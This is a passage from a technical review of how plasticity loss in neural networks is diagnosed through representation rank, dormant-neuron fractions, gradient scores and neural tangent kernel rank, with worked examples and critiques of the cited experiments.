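where σ₁ is the largest singular value of Φ and σ_d the smallest. In offline training on a small dataset, it improved the scores of a basic value-based agent on all 16 Atari games, with a median gain of 74.5%. A more advanced offline method improved on 11 of the 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. For agents that collected their own data, the penalty raised Rainbow's median score by 20.6% but lowered the basic agent's by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues themselves conclude that it treats a symptom.

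The penalty depends on the scale of the activations as well as their rank. Halving all the singular values reduces it to a quarter but leaves the energy rank unchanged, so training can lower the penalty partly by shrinking the activations. Any gain from the penalty might therefore come from the smaller scale.

Lyle and colleagues' remedy adds ten extra outputs to the last hidden layer and trains them to stay close to 100 times their values at initialisation. It usually increased the feature rank, and it greatly improved play in Montezuma's Revenge. To test whether the remedy works simply by preserving some random features for the output layer to use, they attached the features of a separate random network to the last hidden layer of an ordinary agent. This should raise the rank of the combined representation without interfering with the rest of the network, but the agent played no better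 than before. The benefit must therefore come from the remedy's effect on how the earlier layers learn, which is not part of the output-layer argument.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested whether Kumar and colleagues' penalty preserves trainability. They used 1,280 MNIST images that a linear network can classify perfectly whatever the labels, and shuffled the labels after every 200 passes through the data. The networks had leaky ReLU neurons, which pass on a small fraction of negative sums instead of replacing them with zero. Over 30 runs, the penalty raised the energy rank but did not prevent the loss of plasticity. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, both rank and final error rose. The penalty could add some error by competing with the task, but a constant handicap would raise the error equally on every task and so would not explain this growth. In tanh networks in the same setting, rank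 fell without any loss of plasticity.

Prakash and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on low effective rank in the fully connected layers. They chose this method because they had derived a link between the rank of the activations and the rank of the Hessian. They tested it on Permuted MNIST, Continual ImageNet, a CIFAR-100 stream with a growing number of classes, and Slippery Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to adapt to changes in friction. The rank penalty alone did not preserve plasticity in any of the four settings, although it did in one individual run on Continual ImageNet. Combined with an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small, it preserved plasticity in all four.

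| Method | Permuted MNIST | Continual ImageNet | Growing CIFAR-100 | Slippery Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Effective-rank penalty | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| L2 penalty | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Both penalties | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

L2 alone was enough in three of the settings, so the evidence for adding the rank penalty comes mainly from Continual ImageNet. The comparison there is hard to interpret because Prakash and colleagues tuned each method separately, and the best step size for the rank penalty was ten times smaller without L2 than with it. The penalty alone may therefore have been too weak to raise the rank much. It still failed on Permuted MNIST, which is a fairer test because the step size was the same with and without L2.

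L2 regularization is likely important because effective rank ignores scale, so a rank penalty doesn't stop weights and activations from growing. The combination may work because L2 limits that growth, which effective rank doesn't measure.

*Factor Imbalance and Plasticity Loss in Low-Rank Factorized Networks* studies networks whose rank is limited by design. In a factorised network, each large weight matrix is the product AB of two thin ones, and its rank cannot exceed their shared inner dimension. This limits the rank of the activations only indirectly, since ReLU can raise it again. Factorised networks adapted worse to later tasks than networks with full matrices, which is consistent with low rank being the cause. However, freezing a factor substantially changed the pattern of degradation, even though the limit on rank stayed the same. The study therefore attributes much of the problem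 to how the two factors train together, especially to an imbalance between them. Penalising the imbalance restored some of the lost plasticity.

Rescaling shows how such an imbalance can matter. Multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves their product unchanged, along with all the network's activations and every measure of representation rank. But the gradient for A becomes a tenth as large and the gradient for B ten times as large, so the rescaled network learns differently from the original. No diagnostic computed from the activations alone could predict this difference.

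### Cause and symptom

These experiments rule out the simple causal account, in which trainability falls because rank falls and returns when rank is restored, but they do not show that low rank is harmless. In the extreme case where every neuron in the last hidden layer is dead, Φ has rank zero and all gradients vanish except that of the output bias, so the network can learn only a constant. For less severe collapses, the effect depends on whether the earlier layers can still change Φ, which rank does not measure.

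Falling rank is a useful symptom of lost trainability mainly when the networks being compared share an architecture, an optimiser and a type of task. Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), reports that rank and the ability to fit new targets often go together, but that in some cases rank rose while the network got worse at fitting the outputs of random networks. Lyle and colleagues later found that the sign of the correlation depends on how a task gives its rewards. Rank is still used as a diagnostic. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a way to partially reinitialise weights before new data arrive, lists a collapse in effective rank among the known indicators of plasticity loss and counts higher rank among its method's benefits.

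When low rank accompanies a failure to learn, dead neurons often explain both. Gulcehre and colleagues found a strong correlation between rank and the number of dead neurons at the end of training, and they attribute both the low rank and the poor scores in the second collapse to dead neurons. If 400 of a layer's 512 neurons are dead, its rank cannot exceed 112. In such cases, counting dead neurons is simpler than computing singular values, and it also identifies which neurons have stopped working.

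## Active-neuron fraction

The active-neuron fraction is the share of hidden neurons that still respond noticeably to the network's inputs. Like representation rank, it requires only a forward pass through the checkpoint, but it can be calculated without computing singular values.

### Scoring neurons by their activations

The standard definition comes from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who compare each neuron with the others in its layer. If hᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, its score is

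sᵢ = (mean of |hᵢ(x)| over the inputs) / (average of these means over all neurons in the layer).

The scores in a layer therefore average 1. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ, and the active-neuron fraction is the share of neurons with scores above τ.

Suppose the five neurons of a layer have mean absolute activations of 4, 3, 2.9, 0.1 and 0. Dividing each by the layer's average of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 1.45, 0.05 and 0. Sokar and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.025 and 0.1 in different experiments. At τ = 0 or τ = 0.025, only the last neuron is dormant and the active-neuron fraction is 80%. At τ = 0.1, the fourth neuron is also dormant and the fraction is 60%. A neuron's score also depends on the other neurons in its layer. If the first neuron's mean activation grew from 4 to 40, the fourth neuron's score would fall to about 0.011, making it dormant at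 τ = 0.025 even though its own activation had not changed.

A dead neuron always has a score of 0, but a dormant neuron need not be dead. For example, the fourth neuron might output 10 on one input in a hundred and zero on the rest, which could make it a useful detector of a rare feature. A neuron is saturated if its activation function is flat at the weighted sums it receives, so small changes in those sums don't change its output. Dead ReLU neurons are saturated, and so is a tanh neuron whose output is stuck near 1, even though it may be among the most active in its layer. Papers usually allow some tolerance in these definitions. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) counts a neuron as dead if its output is practically zero on more than 95% of inputs, which would include the rare-feature detector.

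*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a different fraction, the share of neurons with a positive activation on a given input, and *Plasticine* also adopts it. This share has no threshold relative to the layer, and its values are not comparable with those of Sokar and colleagues. If each ReLU neuron in a layer is positive on a different half of the inputs, the share is about 50%, while the score-based fraction can be 100%. If each neuron is positive on a different 1% of the inputs, the share is 1%, although no neuron is dead.

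### Why a dead neuron stops learning

A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and bias b computes the weighted sum z = w·x + b and outputs h = max(0, z). An outgoing weight v passes h on to a neuron in the next layer, whose weighted sum is u. For a single input, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · ReLU′(z) · x,

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂u) · h.

The slope ReLU′(z) is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. If a neuron's z is negative on every input, the gradients of w and the bias are zero because the slope is zero, and the gradient of the outgoing weights is zero because h is zero. Gradient descent then leaves all these parameters unchanged, however large the loss is.

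Joudaki and colleagues prove more generally that a neuron's incoming weights receive no gradient from any batch as long as the neuron stays saturated. They call such neurons frozen units. A frozen tanh neuron harms the network less than a dead ReLU neuron, because its output isn't zero and its outgoing weights can still learn. If it outputs 1 on some inputs and −1 on others, the next layer can use it as a fixed feature.

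A dead neuron can revive if its inputs change, either because earlier layers are still learning or because a new task brings new data. Prakash and colleagues work out how large the change must be for a neuron in the first layer. Suppose z is at most −γ on all the old inputs, and every new input lies within a distance Δ of an old one. Then z can rise by at most Δ‖w‖, so the neuron stays dead if

γ ≥ Δ‖w‖.

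If γ is 2 and ‖w‖ is 1, at least one input must move by more than 2 before the neuron can revive, and even then it may not. In random-label MNIST, only the labels change, so a new task cannot revive a dead neuron in the first layer. A penalty that shrinks w and b in the same proportion cannot revive it either, because z keeps its sign.

Dead neurons also limit the rank of the Hessian, as Prakash and colleagues prove in the first version of their paper, from September 2025. If z is strictly negative on every input, small changes to a dead neuron's parameters have no effect on the network's output, so every second derivative that involves one of them is zero. In a network with I inputs, one hidden layer and O outputs, each neuron has I incoming weights, O outgoing weights and a bias. If k neurons are dead and the network has P parameters in total,

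Hessian rank ≤ P − k(I + O + 1).

A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters. If 40 neurons are dead, the rank can be at most 79,510 − 40 × 795 = 47,710.

The bound means that many dead neurons force the rank down, but a network with no dead neurons can still have a very low rank. The bound also doesn't cover dormant neurons with a small but nonzero output, since the loss can still curve in the directions of their weights. And a network may not need all its neurons. In experiments by Prakash and colleagues, networks with an L2 penalty had many dead neurons even when they kept their plasticity. They conclude that the number of dead neurons is at best a partial proxy for plasticity.

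### Dormancy in reinforcement learning

Sokar and colleagues counted neurons with a score of zero in DQN, a standard value-based agent, while it learned to play Atari games. The share of these neurons rose steadily during training. It also rose in a more recent Atari agent and in agents that controlled simulated robots.

Changing targets appear to be the main cause of dormant neurons. When Sokar and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time, but when they shuffled the labels after every 20 passes through the data, the number jumped at each shuffle. Agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games also accumulated dormant neurons, so new inputs weren't necessary. When agents were trained on the same data with fixed random targets, the number fell.

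DQN normally performs one gradient update for every four steps of play, a replay ratio of 0.25. Higher ratios produced more dormant neurons and lower scores. To test learning ability directly, Sokar and colleagues took a network trained with a replay ratio of 1 and trained it to imitate a successful agent. Its performance declined, while that of a freshly initialised network kept improving. The trained network had many dormant neurons, but it may also have had larger weights or a lower rank, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dormancy.

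Sokar and colleagues then recycled the dormant neurons in their Atari agents, a method they call ReDo. Every 1,000 steps, they gave these neurons new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so a recycled neuron has no immediate effect on the network's output. But its activation is no longer always zero, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient. Once those weights have moved away from zero, the incoming weights receive a gradient too.

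On 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the collapse in scores at high replay ratios. With a ratio of 1, agents scored nearly as high after 2.5 million frames as they did with the default ratio after 10 million. The gains were less clear for simulated robots. For a four-legged robot controlled by networks of half the usual width, the average return rose from 3,964 to 4,472, but the margins of error were 953 and 648. Recycling had little effect on representation rank. In Demon Attack, the plain energy rank of a 512-neuron layer rose only from 449 to 471.

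Performance collapsed when Sokar and colleagues recycled random neurons or the most active ones instead of dormant ones. They also found that removing dormant neurons did not lower an agent's performance. A low activation score therefore identifies neurons that the agent can do without, but it is weaker evidence that those neurons can no longer learn.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) links the active-neuron fraction to learning more directly. A Rainbow agent cycled through several Atari games, spending 20 million frames on each visit. On its tenth visit to the game Alien, the agent's weights changed only 20% as much as on the first. For an agent that played Alien without interruption, the figure was 75%. The loss was still large, so the agent had plenty left to learn, but the gradients had shrunk almost to zero. Less than 1%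 of the neurons in the later hidden layers had a nonzero output. The earlier convolutional layers stayed active, but they receive their gradient through the later layers. A layer may therefore learn little even if its own active-neuron fraction is high.

Abbas and colleagues replaced ReLU with concatenated ReLU, which gives each weighted sum z two outputs, max(0, z) and max(0, −z). One of the two is positive unless z is exactly zero, so about half of the activations stayed nonzero, and the gradients remained large. In a cycle of five games, the agent performed as well on later visits as on earlier ones, or better. When agents learned a single game from scratch, the two activation functions gave comparable results, so concatenated ReLU isn't better in general. The results are averages over only five runs, but they are good evidence that inactive neurons contributed to the loss of plasticity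 in this setting. However, the share of nonzero activations is useless as a diagnostic for networks with concatenated ReLU, because it is about 50% whether or not they can learn.

Ma and colleagues used their version of the active-neuron fraction to identify which part of an agent loses plasticity. Their agents learned from camera images, using an encoder to process the images, an actor to choose actions and a critic to predict rewards. Training on randomly altered copies of the images greatly improved performance and raised the critic's active fraction almost to that of a new network. The fractions of the encoder and the actor changed in much the same way with or without the altered images.

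An experiment tested whether the critic was the problem by adding new trainable weights to the critic or the actor without changing its current output. For agents that had trained without altered images, performance improved markedly when the critic received the new weights. In this case, the active-neuron fraction had correctly identified the critic as the problem.

Ma and colleagues also used the fraction to control training. Their agents started with a replay ratio of 0.5 and switched to 2 once the critic's active fraction changed by less than 0.001 between checks. In a task where a four-legged robot learns to run, the average return was 784, compared with 579 and 417 for the constant ratios and 608 for ReDo at the higher ratio. On 17 Atari games, the mean score was 55.8% of human level, compared with 42.3% for both ReDo and the best constant ratio. However, the rule responds to the fraction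 levelling off, not to its value, and switching at a preset time might have worked as well. After the switch, the critic's active fraction fell faster, yet the agents kept improving. Ma and colleagues call this late decline benign because the agent has only one task to learn.

### Neurons that the fraction misclassifies

Lyle and colleagues found in 2023 that networks often lose plasticity without any saturated neurons, so a high active-neuron fraction does not rule out a loss of plasticity. A low fraction also does not always mean that neurons have stopped learning. The table gives the usual result of the activation score at τ = 0.1 for several kinds of neuron.

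| Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ReLU | No gradient | No gradient | Dormant |
| ReLU that is rarely active | Gradient on a few inputs | Gradient on a few inputs | Often dormant |
| Leaky ReLU, always negative | Small gradient | Small gradient | Dormant |
| Tanh, stuck near 1 or −1 | Almost no gradient | Gradient | Active |
| ReLU that is always positive | Gradient | Gradient | Active |
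| Exact copy of an active neuron | Same gradient as the original | Same gradient as the original | Active |

A leaky ReLU neuron can have low activation and still pass a gradient. If the slope for negative inputs is 0.01, a neuron whose summed input is always negative has about a hundredth of the activation of one whose summed input is positive and of the same size. It therefore counts as dormant, but it still passes 1% of the gradient, and an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient, such as Adam, can make up for much of the reduction. When Sokar and colleagues switched DQN to leaky ReLU, the number of dormant neurons fell only slightly, but many of those that remained may still have been able to learn.

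Tanh neurons have the opposite problem, since they are most active when saturated. On Slowly-Changing Regression, Dohare and colleagues found that plasticity loss was as severe with tanh as with ReLU, and milder but still significant with ELU, a smooth function that levels off only for negative inputs.

A ReLU neuron that is positive on every input also counts as active, although it just passes on its weighted sum. Lyle and colleagues drew attention to such linearised units in 2024. If all the hidden neurons are linearised, the network computes a linear function of its inputs, however many layers it has, and its active-neuron fraction is 100%. Linearisation is easier to reverse than death because the neurons still receive gradients, and training can make their weighted sums negative on some inputs again. (Confusingly, Prakash and colleagues use "dormant" for neurons with a positive output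 on every input.)

The score also stays the same when all the activations in a layer scale by the same factor. If the activations in the five-neuron example shrank to a thousandth of their size, the scores would still be 2, 1.5, 1.45, 0.05 and 0. But the gradient of each outgoing weight is proportional to the activation it carries, so for the same error in the next layer, the gradients would also shrink to a thousandth of their size.

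The active-neuron fraction also doesn't detect duplicate neurons, because each copy may be fully active. Two neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights stay identical during training. Joudaki and colleagues prove this for whole groups of neurons under a weaker condition, in which individual weights may differ as long as certain sums of weights between groups are equal. If all the neurons come in pairs of clones, gradient descent can move the parameters in only about a quarter as many independent directions as in an ordinary network of the same size.

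To test the theorem, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, its neurons were duplicated, and the larger network was trained for 500 more. Neither ordinary gradient descent nor Adam separated the clones. A single step with random noise 1% the size of the gradient began to separate them. Dropout also worked, because it switches off one clone and leaves the other on. Exact cloning is therefore fragile in these networks, though vision transformers moved only a short way from it after a small disturbance.

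Near-duplicate neurons also arise in ordinary training. Joudaki and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 40 tasks, each with five classes of small photographs. As training accuracy fell, the share of either dead or duplicate neurons rose, depending on the architecture. Counting only dead neurons would miss the duplicates, but representation rank can detect them.

Rank and activity can change in opposite directions. In an analysis with Gaussian inputs, Joudaki and colleagues show that lowering a ReLU neuron's bias helps the layer reduce correlations between its inputs, which raises the rank of its output. But it also makes the neuron inactive on more inputs. Training that favours diverse features may therefore make neurons more likely to die.

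### Signs and gradients instead of activations

Unit-sign entropy is a score that treats dead and linearised neurons alike. If p is the share of inputs on which a neuron's weighted sum is positive, its unit-sign entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 0 if the weighted sum always has the same sign and reaches its maximum of 1 if the sum is positive on half the inputs. A ReLU neuron that is active on 1% of the inputs scores about 0.08. The entropy also works for leaky and concatenated ReLU because it uses the weighted sum, not the output. However, it measures how often a neuron switches between its two regimes, not whether the neuron can learn. A saturated tanh neuron that outputs 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half has the highest possible entropy but receives almost no gradient. Clones can also have high entropy, and shrinking a whole layer leaves the entropy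 unchanged.

*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score called GraMa. It has the same form as the score of Sokar and colleagues but replaces a neuron's mean activation with the mean size of its gradient. Training already computes these gradients, so GraMa adds little computation.

Liu and colleagues define the score with ∂L/∂h, the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's output, and state that this gradient is zero for a dead ReLU neuron. That is not generally true, because raising a dead neuron's output might change the loss. Only ∂L/∂z, the gradient with respect to the weighted sum, has to be zero, and their proof is about that gradient. A score computed from ∂L/∂h could therefore classify a dead neuron as healthy.

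In a plain ReLU network that learned a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes, resetting neurons with low gradient scores helped about as much as resetting those with low activation scores. Gradient scores worked better in more complex networks. Liu and colleagues trained a network with layer normalisation and several parallel branches to control simulated dogs and humanoids. Normalisation rescales activations, and adding up the branches mixes their contributions, so the size of an activation is a poorer measure of what a neuron does. Resets based on gradients gave higher returns in all four tasks, while ReDo, which uses activation scores, performed poorly and lowered performance when they doubled the network's depth.

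Liu and colleagues also report that ReDo reset many neurons with large gradients and missed many with small ones. This comparison is partly circular because it uses gradient size to measure the ability to learn. They provide stronger evidence by following 1,000 neurons with very low gradient scores early in training. None of these neurons' scores later rose above the threshold.

The gradient score shares some weaknesses with the activation score. It is relative to the layer's average, so it does not change if all the gradients in a layer shrink by the same factor, and it gives exact clones the same score. Unlike the activation score, it also depends on the labels. A neuron's gradient may be near zero because the neuron is saturated, or because the network has solved the current task and the errors are small. If only some outputs still have errors, neurons that mainly affect the other outputs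 will score low, although they might learn quickly once the labels change.

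## Neural tangent kernel rank

The neural tangent kernel describes how all of a network's parameters together can change its outputs. For a network that is linear in its parameters and trained with squared-error loss, the kernel determines exactly how fast each part of the error shrinks. Kernel rank therefore has the strongest theoretical justification of the four diagnostics.

### Building the kernel

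For a network with a single output f(x), backpropagation gives the gradient of f(x) with respect to all the parameters. This is the gradient of the output, not of the loss, so it needs no label. The gradients for n inputs form the rows of the Jacobian J, and the empirical neural tangent kernel is the n × n matrix of their inner products:

G = JJᵀ, with entries Gᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ).

Each entry measures how much a gradient step on one input also changes the output for another. For example, the straight-line model f(x) = wx + b has the gradient (x, 1), so its kernel on the inputs 1, 2 and −1 is:

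| Input | 1 | 2 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

A gradient step on the input 1 that raises its output by 2 also raises the output for 2 by 3 and leaves the output for −1 unchanged. The kernel has rank 2 because the model has only two parameters. The model can fit targets for all three inputs only if the three input-target points lie on a line.

Lyle and colleagues describe two extreme kernels. If a network doesn't generalise between inputs at all, every entry off the diagonal is zero. If a network ignores its input and outputs a trainable constant, all the entries are equal and the rank is 1.

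The kernel is a sum of contributions from each layer. With a single output, the output layer contributes ΦΦᵀ, where Φ is the representation matrix, so the exact rank of the kernel is at least that of Φ. The other contributions come from the earlier layers, whose training changes Φ. Kernel rank therefore takes these layers into account, while the output-layer argument for representation rank leaves them out.

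### From the kernel to the error

Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors, so that r is the vector of predictions minus labels. One step of gradient descent changes the parameters by −ηJᵀr. If the network is linear in its parameters, the outputs then change by J times that amount, which is −ηGr. The labels stay fixed, so the error changes by the same amount:

r₁ = r₀ − ηGr₀ = (I − ηG)r₀.

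In a linear network J and G never change, so every later step multiplies the error by the same matrix. After k steps,

rₖ = (I − ηG)ᵏ r₀.

The eigenvectors of G split the error into components that evolve independently. A component with initial value a along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − ηλ)ᵏa after k steps. Large eigenvalues therefore mean fast learning, but if ηλ exceeds 2, the component grows with every step. If λ is zero, the component never changes. In the straight-line model, errors of 3, −2 and −1 on the three inputs form such a component, and no change of slope or intercept reduces them. If the loss is an average over n examples instead of a sum, η/n replaces η.

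By the same reasoning, one small step reduces the loss by approximately η rᵀGr. This reduction depends on the labels through r, but the rank of G doesn't. Lyle and colleagues argue heuristically that the kernel is still worth examining. Training may leave a network with a kernel that suits the current errors, but when the targets change, the new errors may lie in directions the kernel no longer covers. A network that has to learn unknown future tasks therefore needs a kernel that has not collapsed.

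### Fast and slow directions

Prakash and colleagues turn the error formula into a threshold for the epsilon-rank. They call an eigenvalue fast if the error in its direction shrinks to a fraction γ or less within the K steps available for a task. Solving (1 − ηλ)ᴷ ≤ γ for λ gives

λ ≥ ε, where ε = (1 − γ^(1/K)) / η.

For η = 0.01, K = 1,000 and γ = 0.001, the 1,000th root of γ is about 0.9931, so ε is about 0.69. The epsilon-rank is the number of eigenvalues at or above ε. The table gives the share of the initial error that remains after 1,000 steps, first for the original kernel and then for the same kernel divided by 1,000.

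| Eigenvalue | Class at γ = 0.001 | Error left | Error left after dividing the kernel by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fast | Practically none | 90% |
| 1 | Fast | 0.004% | 99% |
| 0.69 | Fast | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | Slow | 37% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | Slow | 90% | 99.99% |

An eigenvalue of 0.5 counts as slow, although the error in its direction falls by more than 99%. The classification also depends on γ. With γ = 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.069 and the eigenvalue of 0.1 counts as fast.

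### A necessary condition for learning a task

Suppose a network has learned a task once its loss is at most v. Since the loss is ½‖r‖², the final error must satisfy ‖r_K‖ ≤ √(2v). Prakash and colleagues assume that η times the largest eigenvalue is at most 1, so no component of the error changes sign. Every slow component then keeps more than a fraction γ of its initial size. If P_slow r₀ is the part of the initial error in the slow directions, success requires

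γ‖P_slow r₀‖ ≤ √(2v).

The fast and slow parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to ‖r₀‖². Squaring the condition and dividing by γ²‖r₀‖² gives the share of the squared initial error that must lie in the fast directions:

‖P_fast r₀‖² / ‖r₀‖² ≥ 1 − 2v / (γ²‖r₀‖²).

Prakash and colleagues print √(2v) in place of 2v, which appears to be a misprint. A condition for learning should stay the same if all outputs and labels become ten times as large, which makes both v and ‖r₀‖² a hundred times as large. The ratio keeps its value under this change with 2v but not with √(2v).

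The condition is weak when γ is small. Since 2v/‖r₀‖² is the target loss divided by the initial loss, the right-hand side is positive only if the target is below γ² times the initial loss. With γ = 0.001, the value Prakash and colleagues use in their experiment, the condition rules nothing out unless the loss must fall to less than a millionth of its initial value. The condition is more informative with a larger γ. If the loss must fall to 1% of its initial value, γ = 0.5 gives a required share of 1 − 0.01/0.25, or 96%. With the learning rate and number of steps above, at least 96% of the squared initial error must lie in directions with eigenvalues of about 0.069 or more.

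The condition depends on how much of the error lies in directions the network learns quickly, not on how many such directions there are. As with representation rank, the number of these directions determines the expected share of the error in them only if the error points in a random direction, which it doesn't on natural tasks. Wang and colleagues prove that a network can fail completely to learn even when its kernel rank is high.

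### Scale and the speed of learning

Energy rank, effective rank and stable rank don't depend on the kernel's scale, but the speed of learning does. With a learning rate of 0.01, removing 99% of the error in a direction with eigenvalue 1 takes 459 steps. Dividing the kernel by 1,000 increases this to about 460,000. The epsilon-rank does depend on scale. With ε = 0.69, it includes three of the eigenvalues in the table before the division and none after it.

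A learning rate 1,000 times as large would restore the original speed, but a continual learner normally keeps the same learning rate from task to task. Adam makes up for only part of the lost speed. If the kernel is 1,000 times smaller because all the output gradients shrank in the same proportion, each gradient is about 32 times smaller. Adam still moves the parameters as far as before, but each move changes the outputs about 32 times less.

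Layer normalisation rescales a layer's weighted sums on each input to mean 0 and variance 1, and in networks that use it, growing weights can shrink the kernel in this way. Multiplying all the weights and biases of such a layer by 10 does not change the network's outputs. But each weight must now change ten times as much to have the same effect, so its gradient is a tenth as large and the layer's contribution to the kernel falls to a hundredth of its previous size. If the weights and biases of all the normalised layers grow tenfold, the layers' joint contribution keeps its rank, but their effective learning rate falls to a hundredth.

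Lyle and colleagues observed the corresponding decline in trainability when they trained several architectures for 15 million steps on CIFAR-10 with repeatedly randomised labels. In networks with normalisation, performance on new tasks degraded smoothly as the weights grew. In networks without it, the weights grew rapidly at first, then levelled off because the neurons had saturated and passed on no gradient. Large weights accompanied the loss of plasticity in every architecture, but a more severe loss of plasticity did not always mean larger final weights.

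### The condition number

The condition number, κ = λ_max/λ_min, also summarises the spectrum as the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2020) uses it to measure the trainability of very wide networks at initialisation. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate to about 2/λ_max, and the smallest determines how long the error lasts in the slowest direction. With a learning rate of 1/λ_max, that error shrinks by a fraction 1/κ per step. Removing 99% of it takes 459 steps if κ is 100 and about 46,000 if κ is 10,000.

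Like most measures of rank, the condition number κ stays the same when the kernel is divided by 1,000. This makes it suitable for comparing networks that each use the best learning rate for their kernel, but it can hide a slowdown at a fixed learning rate. The condition number also depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If a dataset contains the same image twice, two rows of the kernel are identical, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and κ is infinite. This does not impede training if both copies have the same label, because the network can fit both with the same output.

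A good condition number (κ) doesn't guarantee a useful network either. In the analysis by Xiao and colleagues, the initial scale of the weights and biases puts a deep network into one of two regimes. In the ordered regime, different inputs lead to nearly the same output, and κ grows exponentially with depth, so very deep networks become untrainable. In the chaotic regime, κ approaches 1 as depth increases, and the kernel becomes almost a multiple of the identity matrix, with the highest possible effective rank. These networks can memorise their training data easily but fail to generalise, because learning about one input has almost no effect on the output for any other.

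At the boundary between the two regimes, the condition number κ approaches (m + 2)/2 for a very deep fully connected network on m inputs. This limit is 33 for a batch of 64 inputs and 501 for a batch of 1,000, so condition numbers from batches of different sizes are not comparable.

Most of the practical evidence for the condition number, κ, concerns choosing an architecture. In *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2021) computed κ for untrained networks from NAS-Bench-201, a collection of image-classification architectures, and compared it with their accuracy after training. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was −0.59, so if there were no ties, the network with the lower κ was more accurate in about 80% of pairs. But these networks differed in architecture, whereas a plasticity diagnostic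 has to distinguish checkpoints that have the same architecture and differ in what they learned before.

### Networks that are linear in their inputs

Lyle and colleagues prove an upper limit on kernel rank for networks whose hidden neurons are all linearised, such as ReLU neurons that are always positive. Such a network is linear in its inputs but not in its parameters. Papers also use "linearised" for networks like those in the error formula above, which are linear in their parameters but not in their inputs.

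A network with two layers of weights and no biases is enough to show the reasoning. If its hidden neurons simply pass on their weighted sums, it computes f(x) = vᵀWx. The gradient with respect to v is Wx, and the gradient with respect to W is vxᵀ. The kernel entry for inputs x and x′ is therefore

xᵀ(WᵀW + ‖v‖²I)x′.

Both gradients are linear in x, and the same holds for any number of layers. If X is the matrix whose columns are the inputs, the whole kernel is XᵀAX for some matrix A that depends only on the weights, so its rank cannot exceed the rank of X. Dead neurons can reduce the kernel's rank further by reducing the rank of A.

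MNIST images have 784 pixels each. On 10,000 of them, the kernel of such a linear network has an exact rank of at most 784, while the kernel of a nonlinear network could reach rank 10,000. Kernel rank can therefore detect linearised neurons, which the active-neuron fraction misses, but only with enough inputs. With a batch of 64 images, the rank is at most 64 for any network with one output.

Sudden changes of task can plausibly produce linear neurons. When Lyle and colleagues gave a trained network new random labels, it first had to unlearn its confidence in the old ones. During this phase, updates to the first layer tended to raise or lower a neuron's weighted sum on all inputs at once, which left many neurons with sums that were always positive or always negative. Some recovered later as the gradients became more diverse.

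### Kernels of networks that have lost plasticity

The main observations of collapsed kernels come from a 2024 preprint by Lyle and colleagues, published in conference proceedings in 2025. They plotted the kernels of four networks as heat maps, each on a batch of 64 inputs. One network had random weights, one had trained on regression targets with a large mean, and two had trained on a sequence of random labels, one using ReLU and the other leaky ReLU.

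The three trained networks had all lost plasticity. Their gradients for different inputs were more similar in direction than those in the random network, and varied more in length. The kernel's off-diagonal entries were close to a low-rank matrix. In the ReLU network, dead neurons had given the kernel a block structure. The regression network's kernel was close to the sum of a diagonal matrix and a rank-1 matrix after only a few hundred steps.

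This pattern does not imply a low kernel rank, because the sum of a positive diagonal matrix and a rank-1 matrix has full exact rank. For example, if the diagonal part is the identity and every entry of the rank-1 part is 10, the kernel on 64 inputs has one eigenvalue of 641 and 63 eigenvalues of 1. Its exact rank is 64, its plain energy rank is 57, its effective rank is about 2, and its squared energy rank is 1. Whether this kernel counts as collapsed therefore depends on the measure.

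Further experiments by Lyle and colleagues suggest that the rank-1 part of the regression network's kernel comes from learned features with a large component that is nearly the same for every input. The network could have output a large constant by increasing the bias of its output layer, but it learned these features instead. In networks without layer normalisation, the largest singular value of the representation matrix was around 10³ for targets with mean zero and around 10⁸ for targets with a mean of 100. Layer normalisation reduced the effect but did not remove it. The eigenvalues of the output layer's contribution to the kernel are the squares of these singular values. In plain gradient descent, such a large eigenvalue would require a very small learning rate, which would slow learning in all other directions.

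Lyle and colleagues conclude that the kernel is useful for diagnosis. Later papers cite them for the stronger claim that low kernel rank consistently indicates plasticity loss. The heat maps are weak evidence for that claim because they compare only a few networks and do not show whether kernel rank would correctly order a larger set of checkpoints.

Kernel rank also falls in ordinary training. Nikolaou and colleagues found that when they trained a small network on more MNIST data, its test loss improved, but its kernel had a lower effective rank at the point of lowest test loss. They suggest that a small network does best by concentrating on the most important directions. A fall in rank may therefore mean that the network has adapted to its task, and only comparing how well it learns the next task can show whether the fall was harmful.

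### Churn in reinforcement learning

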